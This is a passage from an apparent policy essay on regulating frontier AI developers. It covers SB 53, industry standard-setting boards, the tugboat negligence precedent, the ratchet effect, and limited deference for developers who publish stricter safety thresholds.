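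Dean Ball, who proposed certificates from private regulators, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to set the best standards. In its proposal for a federal law, Anthropic accepts minimum standards but asks for "flexible, lightweight requirements." Gallagher concedes that policymakers should probably not write the technical details. She points to accounting, where an expert private board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board, so that companies do not write the rules for their own audits.

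A regulator should not simply copy what most developers already do. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case over a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one too, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The median score among AI developers is 18%, so common practice would set a very low minimum.

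ARI says the minimum should reflect what is feasible, and that if one developer demonstrates stronger measures, the government could require more of everyone in the next cycle. This could make developers reluctant to show what they can do. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which a worker who could beat a target holds back because doing so would raise next year's target.

The blueprint also offers developers no deference. Passing an examination would create no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability, and developers would still have to obey their own frameworks even where these went beyond the minimum. Suppose the government sets the limit at three. If Larch publishes a stricter limit of two and a trial gives 2.1, it has broken its framework, which it would not have done if it had published three. Larch and every other developer would therefore have good reason to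 publish three.

Limited deference could fix this. Below three, a developer could exceed its own stricter published limit if it met the conditions on reasons, challenge and conflicts of interest. Above three, it would get no deference, however careful its decision process. Larch could then publish its limit of two and defend a careful decision to release at 2.1, but not a release at 3.5.
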